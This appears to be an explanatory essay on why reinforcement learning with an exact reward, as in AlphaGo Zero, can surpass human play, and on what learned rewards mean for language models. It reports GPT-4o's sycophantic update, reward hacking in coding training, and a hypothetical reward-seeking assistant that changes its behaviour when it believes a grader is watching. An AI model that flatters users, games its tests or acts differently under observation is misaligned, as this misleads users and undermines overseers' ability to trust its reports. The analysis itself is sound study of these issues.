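# Why reinforcement learning with a known reward can exceed human performance, and what follows for language models trained on learned rewards

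## What are a known reward and a learned reward, and what counts as exceeding human level?

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system tries something, the result receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. AlphaGo Zero, a program trained this way without any human games of Go, became stronger than any human player. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train chat assistants on human ratings, and those assistants soon learn to give answers that raters like, sometimes instead of correct ones.

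The evidence that a program exceeds human level at Go comes partly from games against other programs. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program of that name won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. For assistants, a well-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several likely causes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers.

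### Policy, reward, return and value

A game of Go and a chatbot's reply to "Why is the sky blue?" can both be described in terms of states, actions and a policy. The *state* is the information the system has at a given moment: the stones on the board, or the question plus any reply so far. An *action* is a single choice, such as a move or the next token (a word or piece of a word). The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here it is a neural network, and "language model" usually refers to the policy.

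The *reward* is the number that training tries to make as large as possible on average. In chapter 3 of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, "Finite Markov Decision Processes", Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the natural reward for a board game as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. A chatbot usually receives one score for its whole reply, after the reply is complete. In both cases, nobody shows the system what it should have done instead.

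The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment until the end, G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T. In Go, every term except the last is zero, so the return is the result of the game. For the chatbot, it is the score of the reply.

A *value function* gives the policy's average return from a given state. If a program wins from some position 70% of the time and loses the other 30%, the value of that position is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. The value of the sky question is the average score of the policy's replies to it. In the book's opening chapter, *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto stress that rewards come directly from the environment, whereas the system has to estimate values from experience. In Go, for example, sacrificing stones earns no reward at the time but can raise the value of the position.

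### How developers train a language model

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token across a vast body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The RLHF Book, by the researcher Nathan Lambert, shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base responding to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and fragments of news.

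In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions with good answers and train the base model, still by next-token prediction, to reproduce the answers. According to The RLHF Book, the number of examples grew from about 10,000 in the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 to about a million for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Other language models wrote most of the Tülu 3 examples.

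In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which reply people will prefer. The policy then generates replies to a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. Each score applies to a whole reply, so the training algorithm has to use one number to adjust the probabilities of hundreds of tokens.

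Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the same algorithms but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the reply, for instance by comparing its final answer with the known one. RLVR took about 147,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek's R1, which made the method famous in January 2025, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining. Reinforcement learning's share of computing has risen since. Developers also combine different kinds of reward. OpenAI says its reward signals take into account factors including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

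Ratings don't explain all of a model's tendency to please users. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 saved versions of open models, from base model to release, on multiple-choice questions. When they inserted claims such as "I think the answer is B" before the question, every base model gave weight to them, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable source's. When the user merely objected after the model had answered, base models largely kept their answer, while every version with later training dropped its answer more often than its base model did. Training after pretraining therefore makes models more likely to give way to an objection, though it includes supervised fine-tuning as well as training on preferences.

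### Three grades of reward

A reward is exact, or *known*, when a fixed rule computes it and captures the whole task. The result of a Go game is an exact reward because the task is to win under the rules. A computer-checked proof of a given statement also qualifies, because the statement follows if every step passes the checker. The reward is exact only for the statement as given, since a flawless proof of a badly translated question also passes. Designers can spoil an exact reward by also rewarding subgoals. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, because it might learn to take pieces even when that loses the game.

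Whether a reward rule is exact depends on the task. If the owner of a Go program wanted a pleasant practice partner for beginners, the win-or-lose reward would be a *proxy reward*, one that training optimises in place of what the owner wants.

Many rewards for language models are checkable but incomplete. Lambert's *Lecture 5* gives two small examples. A model asked to sum the primes below 20 earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77, and a model asked to write a function for the nth Fibonacci number earns 1 if the function returns 55 for n = 10. But a function that returns 55 for every input would earn the same reward, and so would a sum of 77 reached through two arithmetic errors that cancel out.

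Real test suites have such gaps too. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small code model on the short suites and then examined every program that had earned a reward but failed the longer suite. About 48% of these programs were wrong, and the other failures came from problems with the tests themselves. After 400 training steps, a model trained on the longer suite scored only 0.2 percentage points higher on new problems. This suggests that the gaps do little harm to small models in short runs, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

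Tests can also reject working solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* audited part of a benchmark of real software repairs and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests with this flaw. The share across the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit covered problems that models often failed. A solution can also pass every test while defeating the purpose of the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, reviewed a coding model's attempts during training. In about 4% of attempts the model had retrieved an existing solution, and those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for attempts in general.

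A program may have nothing to check in an essay or a piece of advice, so developers use a *learned reward*, which can be a reward model or a general-purpose language model acting as a judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a common way to use an AI judge. Developers write a rubric of explicit quality criteria, the judge scores each criterion, and a formula combines the scores into one number. This method can be used for tasks that no unit test covers, but the reward is only as good as the judge. Studies cited in *Judging the Judges* (2026) find that the position and length of an answer bias single AI judges, and that their scores vary between runs.

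*The Verification Horizon* describes a trade-off among these options for coding. Unit tests are cheap to run and fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. AI judges cover more but are easier to game. Human experts do well on both coverage and resistance to gaming, but they cannot review millions of attempts.

The distinction between known and learned rewards doesn't depend on whether the reward stays the same during training, because a fixed reward can still be wrong. A frozen reward model gives the same reply the same score every time, just as the rules of Go always give the same winner for the same final position. If the model scores flattery too highly, it does so throughout training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) holds a learned reward fixed and shows mathematically that optimising it increases agreement with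 users' false beliefs when agreeing replies are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones. A weak test suite likewise accepts the same wrong program on every attempt. Random scoring errors tend to average out over a long run, but a constant error rewards the same mistake every time. Conversely, a panel of doctors might score one answer differently from week to week and still be right on average.

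### KL divergence: how far has the policy moved?

Because a learned reward can be wrong, developers usually limit how far training can move the policy from its starting point. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a weighted average, over all possible answers, of the natural logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its old one. The weights are the new probabilities, and the unit is the nat.

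Suppose a model gives one particular answer to a question 10% of the time. Training raises that to 50% and cuts all the other answers, in proportion, from 90% to 50%. The divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) ≈ 0.805 − 0.294 ≈ 0.51 nats.

Raising the answer all the way to 100% would cost ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. For an answer that the starting model gave once in a million tries, the same certainty would cost 13.8 nats. (The measure isn't symmetric: going from 50% back to 10% costs 0.37 nats, not 0.51.)

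In the usual RLHF objective, training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, where the developer chooses β. If the favoured answer scores 1 and all others score 0, raising its probability from 10% to 50% adds 0.4 to the average reward. With β = 0.1, the penalty for this change is only about 0.05. With β = 1, the penalty is 0.51, which exceeds the gain, and the objective is highest when the answer's probability is about 23%. The penalty depends only on how far the model moves from the original, so it is the same for a move towards a correct answer as for an equally large move towards a flattering one. Lambert notes that developers often drop the penalty when they train on mathematics problems with checkable answers, where they have less reason to distrust the reward.

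### Which humans, and how often?

The average adult cannot play Go, so even a mediocre program exceeds "human level" if that means the average adult. Go programs drew attention for beating the best experts. With language models, it also matters whether a system exceeds the people who supplied its training signal by writing example answers or comparing replies. For example, a model that learned from the ratings of contractors with no medical training might answer questions about heart disease better than any of them could, but still be well below a cardiologist. AlphaGo Zero had no human teachers, so the relevant comparison is with experts.

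A system can also exceed people on average but fall below them in the worst case. Reinforcement learning, as defined above, maximises an average, and its objective sets no minimum for the worst result. A model that gives better advice than a doctor in 98 cases out of 100 and dangerous advice in the other two may still score higher overall. Whether that is good enough depends partly on who chooses the cases. An opponent can steer a Go game towards positions that a program handles badly, and a user can steer a conversation with a chatbot in a similar way.

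A model can also score well overall and still have a fault that nobody measured. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update on the basis of the favourable results.

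### Two meanings of "learned objective"

The phrase "learned objective" can refer to the learned reward, which is a scoring function that developers fit to judgements and use during training, or to a goal that the policy itself acquires through training. Developers can query the learned reward directly by giving it two replies and comparing the scores, but they have to infer any goal inside the policy from its behaviour or internal workings.

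Textbook language makes it easy to confuse the objective a designer sets with what a network learns. In *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Barto write that the agent's sole objective is to maximise its total reward over the long run. That describes the problem the designer has set, but not what a particular network has learned by the end of training, when the scoring stops and only the policy is used.

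Suppose that training on user ratings has produced an assistant that agrees too much. It may just have a habit of agreeing. It may instead aim at the user's approval. Or it may aim at whatever it believes the grader rewards, even against what users or developers want, which is called *reward-seeking*. All three would look much the same on the training prompts. If the assistant learned that its replies were going to a grader who marks down flattery, the habit would persist, but a reward-seeking model would become blunt.

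The rules of Go determine exactly what AlphaGo Zero's training rewarded, but whether the finished network represents winning as a goal or is only disposed to choose extremely good moves depends on the network itself.

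## How far can a system get by imitating people?

Developers can train a policy without a reward by having it copy people. In the simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, they record what a demonstrator did in each state, then train a network to predict the action from the state. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both work this way, with the next token as the action.

The training signal is a loss, a number that training minimizes. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe a basic version in which the loss is the share of steps where the policy's choice differs from the demonstrator's. Language models use the logarithmic loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the demonstrator's choice. Neither loss depends on whether the demonstrator's choice was good.

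Suppose strong chess players in a certain position play move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time. A third move, C, wins by force, but none of them plays it. The policy with the lowest average loss copies the players' percentages exactly and has a loss of 0.33 nats. A policy that plays C 50% of the time, A 45% and B 5% has a loss of 1.02 nats. Imitation training would therefore push this policy away from the winning move.

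According to *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), imitation usually trains faster than reinforcement learning, which can need thousands or millions of steps of trial and error. This speed is one reason imitation is popular. A policy trained by imitation can also handle much larger problems than its demonstrator could practically work through.

### How small errors add up

In a long task, a policy that copies well can still do much worse than its demonstrator. A careful driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of that driver contain few examples of steering back from the verge. A cloned policy that drifts a little to one side soon reaches states that are not in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

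Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let e be the chance of a mistake at each step, measured in the states that the demonstrator visits, and let T be the number of steps. If the policy recovers at once from every mistake, it makes about eT mistakes in total. In the worst case it never recovers, and every step after the first mistake goes wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T steps, a first mistake at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. The expected cost is at most

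e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e × T(T + 1)/2,

which is on the order of eT². With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the policy averages 0.1 mistakes if it always recovers and about 5 if it never does. Over 200 steps the first figure doubles to 0.2, while the other roughly quadruples to 20.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note that the cost does grow this fast in some tasks, and they propose a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The policy acts on its own, an expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would take, and the policy trains again on all the data collected so far. The recordings then include the verge as well as the middle of the lane. If the expert can recover from a bad action within a few steps, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. DAgger outperformed earlier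 methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. But the labels are still the expert's choices, so the method doesn't help the policy find better actions than the expert's.

Later work shows that a clone's shortfall need not grow with the square of the task's length T, even if the learner can't query the expert during training. Foster and colleagues analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, using a single network for every step and an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. Under these conditions, the number of demonstrations needed grows at most in proportion to T, and it doesn't grow at all if the total reward for the task stays within a fixed range. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between clone and expert did not widen on longer tasks.

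Most of that analysis assumes that the network can copy the expert exactly. A robot whose sensors or joints differ from a person's can't do this. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that such a learner can't avoid making some mistakes, and must interact with its environment to find out which ones seriously hurt its performance.

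### Beating the teachers by averaging

A clone can also do better than its demonstrator. Bratko (1997) describes this "clean-up effect" in a summary of experiments in which programs copied people balancing poles, piloting aircraft and operating cranes. The effect probably arises because a person's slips vary from one attempt to the next, so a clone that always takes the person's usual action leaves out the slips.

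Imitating a crowd of demonstrators can produce a policy that plays better than the average demonstrator. Suppose 100 players face a position with seven plausible moves. Forty choose the best move, and ten choose each of the other six. A policy that reproduces these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time, like the average player, while a policy that always picks the most common move plays the best move every time.

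Developers can shift a model from one behaviour to the other with a setting called the *temperature*. At temperature 1, the model chooses moves with the probabilities it has learned. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between these probabilities. At 0.5, for instance, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises the best move in this example from 40% to 73%. At temperatures close to 0, the model almost always plays its most probable move.

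In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on chess. They trained three small language models on the text of online games, one on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The text included each game's moves and result, but not the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against weak settings of the chess engine Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move within five tries.

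At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached ratings of around 1500, but they outperformed the players they imitated only at low temperatures. The 1500 model did not outperform its players. A rating of 1500 is modest, since the lowest Stockfish setting in the test was rated about 1550.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that low temperature is necessary for a model to outperform the best expert if every expert is equally likely to have supplied the move in any given position. At temperature 1, a model that reproduces such data earns the average of the experts' rewards, which can't be higher than the best expert's reward.

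Much of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the 1000 model, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably for much of a game and then lose through a blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

The method depends on that variety. The researchers measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found the least variation in the set of games that included players rated up to 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but that the same isn't true of 1500-rated players compared with 2000-rated ones. Presumably, stronger players have a larger proportion of their mistakes in common.

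Averaging doesn't remove shared mistakes, and it can make them more frequent. Suppose that 50 of the 100 players fall for a tempting capture, 40 find the best move and ten play something else. A model trained on their games plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1, but near temperature 0 it plays the capture every time. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as the removal of errors, and say it offers no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert.

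### Combining many specialists

A model trained on a large body of text can also have broader knowledge than any one expert, because it learns from cryptographers, lawyers and literary scholars. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied this with invented facts about fictional people and places, which a model could not have learned in pretraining. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs that mixed true facts with false ones. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on their paragraphs answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

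The researchers then gave each expert a speciality, so that an expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts and was more likely to write about facts in subjects they knew better. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. A model can therefore learn the specialists' answer even if most people would get the question wrong, provided those people rarely write about it. If laypeople who shared a misconception wrote most of the text about a disease, the model would tend to repeat the misconception.

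Some questions require facts from more than one expert. One expert might know which country a person was born in, and another might know that country's capital, but neither could name the capital of the person's birth country. A somewhat larger model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing a common answer of the right type. It answered over 60% correctly when it wrote out the intermediate fact first. No single contributor could have given these answers, but the data contained every fact they required. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

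### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) makes a more general argument against a human ceiling in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He argues that predicting a piece of text can take more intelligence than writing it. He suggests that the web probably contains a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. Someone writing "8,633, 89, 97" only has to multiply the primes, but a model predicting what follows "8,633" has to find them, which becomes far harder than multiplying as the primes grow.

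The results section of a scientific paper is a more ordinary case. The scientists write down what happened in their experiment, but a model predicting the text has to forecast the results. Human errors are another case, because people make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires detailed knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who can play someone's errors accurately without being prone to them herself.

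He was answering the claim that training a model to imitate human text does not push it to learn abilities that humans lack. The argument refutes that claim, because a model that already predicts text as well as any person can still lower its loss by predicting better.

One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objects that people also face prediction tasks of unlimited difficulty, since the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input. But what people achieve depends on their limited resources, and the same is true of networks. A network with limited capacity would waste much of it by trying to predict random mistakes.

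Better prediction doesn't always produce better answers. When the next words in a text record a fact about the world, such as a prime factor or the outcome of an experiment, the most likely continuation is usually correct, so a good enough predictor could give answers that the writers couldn't have worked out themselves. But if the text records a person's choice, the most likely continuation is whatever a person would probably choose. For example, a network that perfectly predicted games between 1000-rated players might need to analyse positions better than the players do to predict their blunders, but with its moves sampled at temperature 1, it would still blunder as often as they do.

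The system therefore needs a way to select the better play. Sampling at a low temperature does this when mistakes are independent. A prompt can do it too. If the training data contained headings that announce games between grandmasters, putting such a heading in the prompt makes strong moves more likely.

Compounding errors are again a concern in long answers. Another commenter on the same post, drawing on an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, notes that each token a model generates can take it a little further from the human text it learned from. In chess commentary, for example, a model may report a capture that never happened and then continue as if it had. Others reply that a model, like a writer, can notice an error and correct it. The evidence from Foster and colleagues gives limited support to the concern. In their small language-generation experiments, text length made little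 difference to how well the model imitated its source, although the results were less clear than for the robot and the Atari game.

None of this helps a model choose move C, the winning move that nobody plays. Lowering the temperature never changes the order of the moves, so C stays at the bottom. We can prompt the model to play like someone stronger than any player in the data, but the training games don't show how such a player would move. Even if the network had learned enough about chess to recognise that C wins, the loss would still penalise it for choosing C. To make the model prefer C, training needs a signal that can rank a new action above everything in the data. People can provide some of this signal by ranking demonstrations from worse to better. In Go, the result of the game provides it, and a network that learned from its own results beat a counterpart trained on human games.

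## How does optimising a known reward take a system past human play?

When a Go program plays a new move, the game continues to the end and the rules determine who won. Nobody rates the move itself. If every professional considered a move a mistake but it won more often than the alternatives, training would still make the program more likely to play it.

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the original AlphaGo played the famous Move 37, which helped it win. The move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, according to DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. If that figure is roughly how often a human expert would choose the move, a perfect imitator would almost never play it.

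### A choice between two moves

Suppose that experts who reach a certain position play move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time. They go on to win 50% of the games in which they play A and 60% of those in which they play B. Perhaps B looks ugly, or their teachers warned against it. A policy that imitates these experts perfectly has a win rate of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.51.

Lowering the temperature makes the imitator slightly worse, because it then always plays A and wins 50%.

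Reinforcement learning scores each move by its *advantage*, which is the average return after that move minus the policy's average return from the same position. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, move B has an advantage of 0.60 − 0.51 = +0.09, and move A has 0.50 − 0.51 = −0.01.

A *policy gradient* method adjusts the policy a little at a time in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. In the simplest case the policy stores one score per move, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the update for a single choice like this one:

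new score = old score + step size × probability of the move × advantage of the move.

Probability times advantage is 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 for B and 0.9 × (−0.01) = −0.009 for A. B's score rises and A's falls by the same amount, so the policy plays B slightly more often. The next update repeats the calculation with the new probabilities. With a step size of 0.4, B reaches a probability of 50% after about 170 updates and 90% after about 330, when the policy wins 59% of its games. The win rate then rises slowly towards 60%, because B's advantage shrinks as B becomes the policy's usual move.

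A real program doesn't have the win rates, so it has to estimate the gradient from games. If it plays B and wins, the reward is 0.49 above the policy's average and B's score goes up, while a loss is 0.51 below the average and lowers the score. One game is weak evidence, but over many games with B these differences average 0.6 × 0.49 − 0.4 × 0.51 = 0.09, which is B's advantage again.

DeepMind used this method in the first AlphaGo. Its researchers trained a network to imitate human experts, then refined it with policy gradients, using the results of games against earlier versions of itself. The refined network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only to imitate.

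### When the better move is very rare

Now suppose the experts play B only once in a million times. B's advantage is slightly larger than before, at almost 0.10, but the update multiplies it by B's probability, which is 0.000001. Even with exact win rates, the policy would need about 12.5 million updates to raise B to 50%, and B's probability would stay below 1 in 100,000 for about 90% of those updates.

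Another difficulty is that a program that learns from games gets no evidence about a move until it plays it. In 100,000 games from this position, the program has only about a 10% chance of playing B at all. It would need to try B roughly 100 times to distinguish a 60% win rate from a 50% one with reasonable confidence, which means about 100 million games. Once it had tried B often enough, the reward would lead it to prefer B, so the bottleneck is *exploration*, which means trying actions that the current policy rarely takes.

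A fairly good move can also delay the discovery of the best one. Mei and colleagues consider three moves with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy that starts by playing them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. In the first update, the second-best move's score rises more than four times as fast as the best move's. The policy soon plays the second-best move most of the time, which leaves the best move with a low probability and an advantage of only about 0.1. When they swapped the starting probabilities of the two good moves, the policy quickly came to favour the best move.

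Mei and colleagues prove that with exact gradients this method always approaches the best policy eventually, but it can take a very long time. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed tasks with many steps in which the number of updates needed grows at least exponentially with how far ahead the policy has to plan, even with exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) attributes the slowness to best actions whose probability is close to zero. Li and colleagues designed their tasks to be hard, so ordinary tasks may not take this long, but the tasks do show that a correct reward is not enough for learning at a practical speed.

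### The policy improvement theorem

Policy gradients take small steps, but the *policy improvement theorem* shows that a program can safely make much larger changes if it knows the correct values. The theorem also applies to whole games, not just single choices.

Let V(s) be the value of state s under the current policy, and let Q(s, a) be the average return if the player takes action a in state s and then follows the current policy for the rest of the game. Suppose a new policy chooses, in every state, an action a with Q(s, a) ≥ V(s). By the policy improvement theorem, the new policy's value is at least V(s) in every state, and strictly greater wherever Q(s, a) > V(s).

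This is less obvious than it may look, because Q measures how well the player does after changing one move and then following the old policy, whereas the new policy may change every later move too.

The proof introduces the changes one at a time. Consider a player who uses the new policy for the first k moves and the old policy afterwards, and let W(k) be that player's average result. W(0) is the value of the old policy. W(1) is at least as high, because that is exactly the condition on Q. The players behind W(1) and W(2) make the same first move, so they reach the same positions with the same probabilities. They differ only in the second move, where the condition on Q applies again, so W(2) is at least W(1). The same step works for every later move until the game ends after at most T moves:

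value of old policy = W(0) ≤ W(1) ≤ W(2) ≤ … ≤ W(T) = value of new policy.

A program can then work out the values of the new policy, improve it in the same way, and repeat. Researchers call this loop *policy iteration*. If the numbers of states and actions are finite, the loop reaches an optimal policy after a finite number of rounds. This is because each round produces a strictly better policy until no change to a single action helps, and a policy that no such change can improve is optimal. The argument does not depend on human play. A program might start from a policy that copies experts or from random moves, and in either case it can pass expert level on the way to an optimal policy.

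The theorem requires exact values, but Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible board configurations, so a program has to estimate the values. Suppose a program always plays move A, which wins 50% of the time, and estimates that move B wins 65% of the time when it actually wins 45%. If the program switches to B because B has the highest estimate, its win rate falls by five percentage points.

Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* that popular algorithms reduce this danger by limiting how far each update can move the policy. They propose a rule that also shrinks each move's estimated advantage, by more when the estimate is less certain. The rule improved overall performance in experiments that included chess and small-board Go. Methods used in practice therefore rely on each step being likely to improve the policy, and on some way of correcting mistakes.

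### How AlphaGo Zero improves a policy by searching

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero as an approximate form of policy iteration. Its neural network takes in the current board, the seven positions before it, and whose turn it is. It outputs a probability p for each of the 361 points on the board and for passing, and a number v between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player to move. The network starts with random parameters, so both outputs are useless at first.

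Before each move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations from the current position. During training it runs 1,600 simulations per move, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a path through the positions that the search has already explored. At every position on the path, it takes the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N).

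Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through the move, and P is the network's probability for the move. N is the number of times the search has tried the move from that position, "total visits" is the sum of N over all the moves available there, and c is a constant that controls exploration. A move scores well if it has led to good positions, or if the network gives it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, or the search uses the actual result if the game is over. The search then updates N and Q for every move on the path. At the end, each move's share of the visits becomes its probability under the search policy.

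The two-move example shows why the search policy can be better than the network. On the scale from −1 to +1, A's 50% win rate corresponds to a Q of 0, and B's 60% to a Q of 0.2. Suppose that c is 1, the network gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%, and it evaluates the resulting positions accurately. If the search had divided its first 100 visits in the same proportions, the exploration terms would be about 0.10 for A and 0.09 for B, so the next visit would go to B because of its higher Q. After 1,600 simulations, A has about 180 visits and B about 1,420. The search policy therefore gives A about 11% and B 89%, which raises the win rate from the network's 51% to about 59%.

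If the network gives B a probability of one in a million, the search alone doesn't help. An untried move starts with a Q of 0, the same as A's, so B gets its first visit only when the number of visits to A reaches the ratio of their probabilities. That takes about nine visits in the 90–10 case and about a million here. AlphaGo Zero therefore adds noise to the network's probabilities at the current position. It multiplies them by 0.75 and distributes the remaining 0.25 randomly, with most of it going to a few moves. If B gets 4% of the noise, its probability rises to 1%, and the search tries it after about 75 visits to A. By a rough calculation, B would get at least that much in about one search in 50 on an open board. Once the search tries B and finds its Q of 0.2, most of the remaining visits go to B.

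This search is closely related to the KL penalty in RLHF. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) shows that the visit shares approximately maximise the average Q minus a penalty for moving away from the network's probabilities. The penalty is a KL divergence with the two policies in the opposite order from the usual RLHF penalty. Its weight falls as the number of simulations grows, so a longer search depends more on the evaluations and less on the network's starting probabilities.

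Short searches are less reliable. Grill and colleagues point out that training can't raise the probability of a move that the search never tries, and that performance drops sharply when there are few simulations for the number of available moves. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, isn't guaranteed to improve when the search is small. A later variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, draws a set of candidate moves and repeatedly discards the weaker ones, which guarantees improvement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a guarantee as unusual for tree search. The claim that search improves AlphaGo Zero's policy rests mainly on the system's results.

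### What the network learns from each game

The program plays both sides of a game, running a new search before every move. For the first 30 moves, it picks each move at random, with probability proportional to how often the search visited it, so that the games differ. After that, it plays the most-visited move. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. To save time, the program resigns positions that look hopeless, but it plays 10% of its games to the end to check how often it would have resigned a game it could have won. It adjusts the threshold for resigning to keep the rate of these mistaken resignations below 5%.

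Every position in the game then becomes a training example with two targets: the search probabilities π (a symbol that stands for the policy found by the search) and the final result z. The result is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over all moves a, and c is now a different constant, equal to 0.0001.

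The squared term, (z − v)², compares the predicted result with the actual one. If the network predicts 0.4 and the player wins, the term is 0.36. If the player loses, it is 1.96. If players win 70% of games from a certain kind of position, the average squared error is lowest at v = 0.4, the true value of those positions. Lucky wins and unlucky losses pull the prediction in opposite directions, but with enough games these errors largely cancel.

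The logarithmic term is the same loss that imitation training uses, with the search in place of a human demonstrator. If the search gives A 11% and B 89% while the network gives them 90% and 10%, this term is about 2.06. It falls to its minimum of about 0.35 when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The network learns to choose, without searching, the moves it previously needed 1,600 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better probabilities and can improve on them again.

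The last term is the sum of the squares of the network's parameters. It penalises large parameters, which helps stop the network from fitting accidental details of particular games.

The result of the game appears only in the squared term, but it also affects the choice of moves. Results train v, the search averages many values of v to get Q, Q directs the visits, and the visits train p. None of these steps uses human judgement, although people chose the network's design and the search settings.

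Since any update might make the program worse, the developers added a check. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best network so far. The developers used the new network to generate further games only if it won more than 55% of those 400.

### What happened in training

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games of self-play. After three hours the program concentrated on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours its games showed a grasp of influence, territory and which groups of stones could survive. It found several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them in favour of previously unknown variations. It learned very late to handle "ladders", long capturing sequences that human players learn in their first lessons.

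After 36 hours of training, the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0, with two hours of thinking time for each side. It ran on one machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, while its opponent used 48.

Silver and Schrittwieser's team then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. They used Elo ratings to compare the result with earlier programs. A 200-point lead in Elo means winning about 75% of the time.

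| Player | Did it learn from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Yes, at first | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, without search | No | 3,055 |

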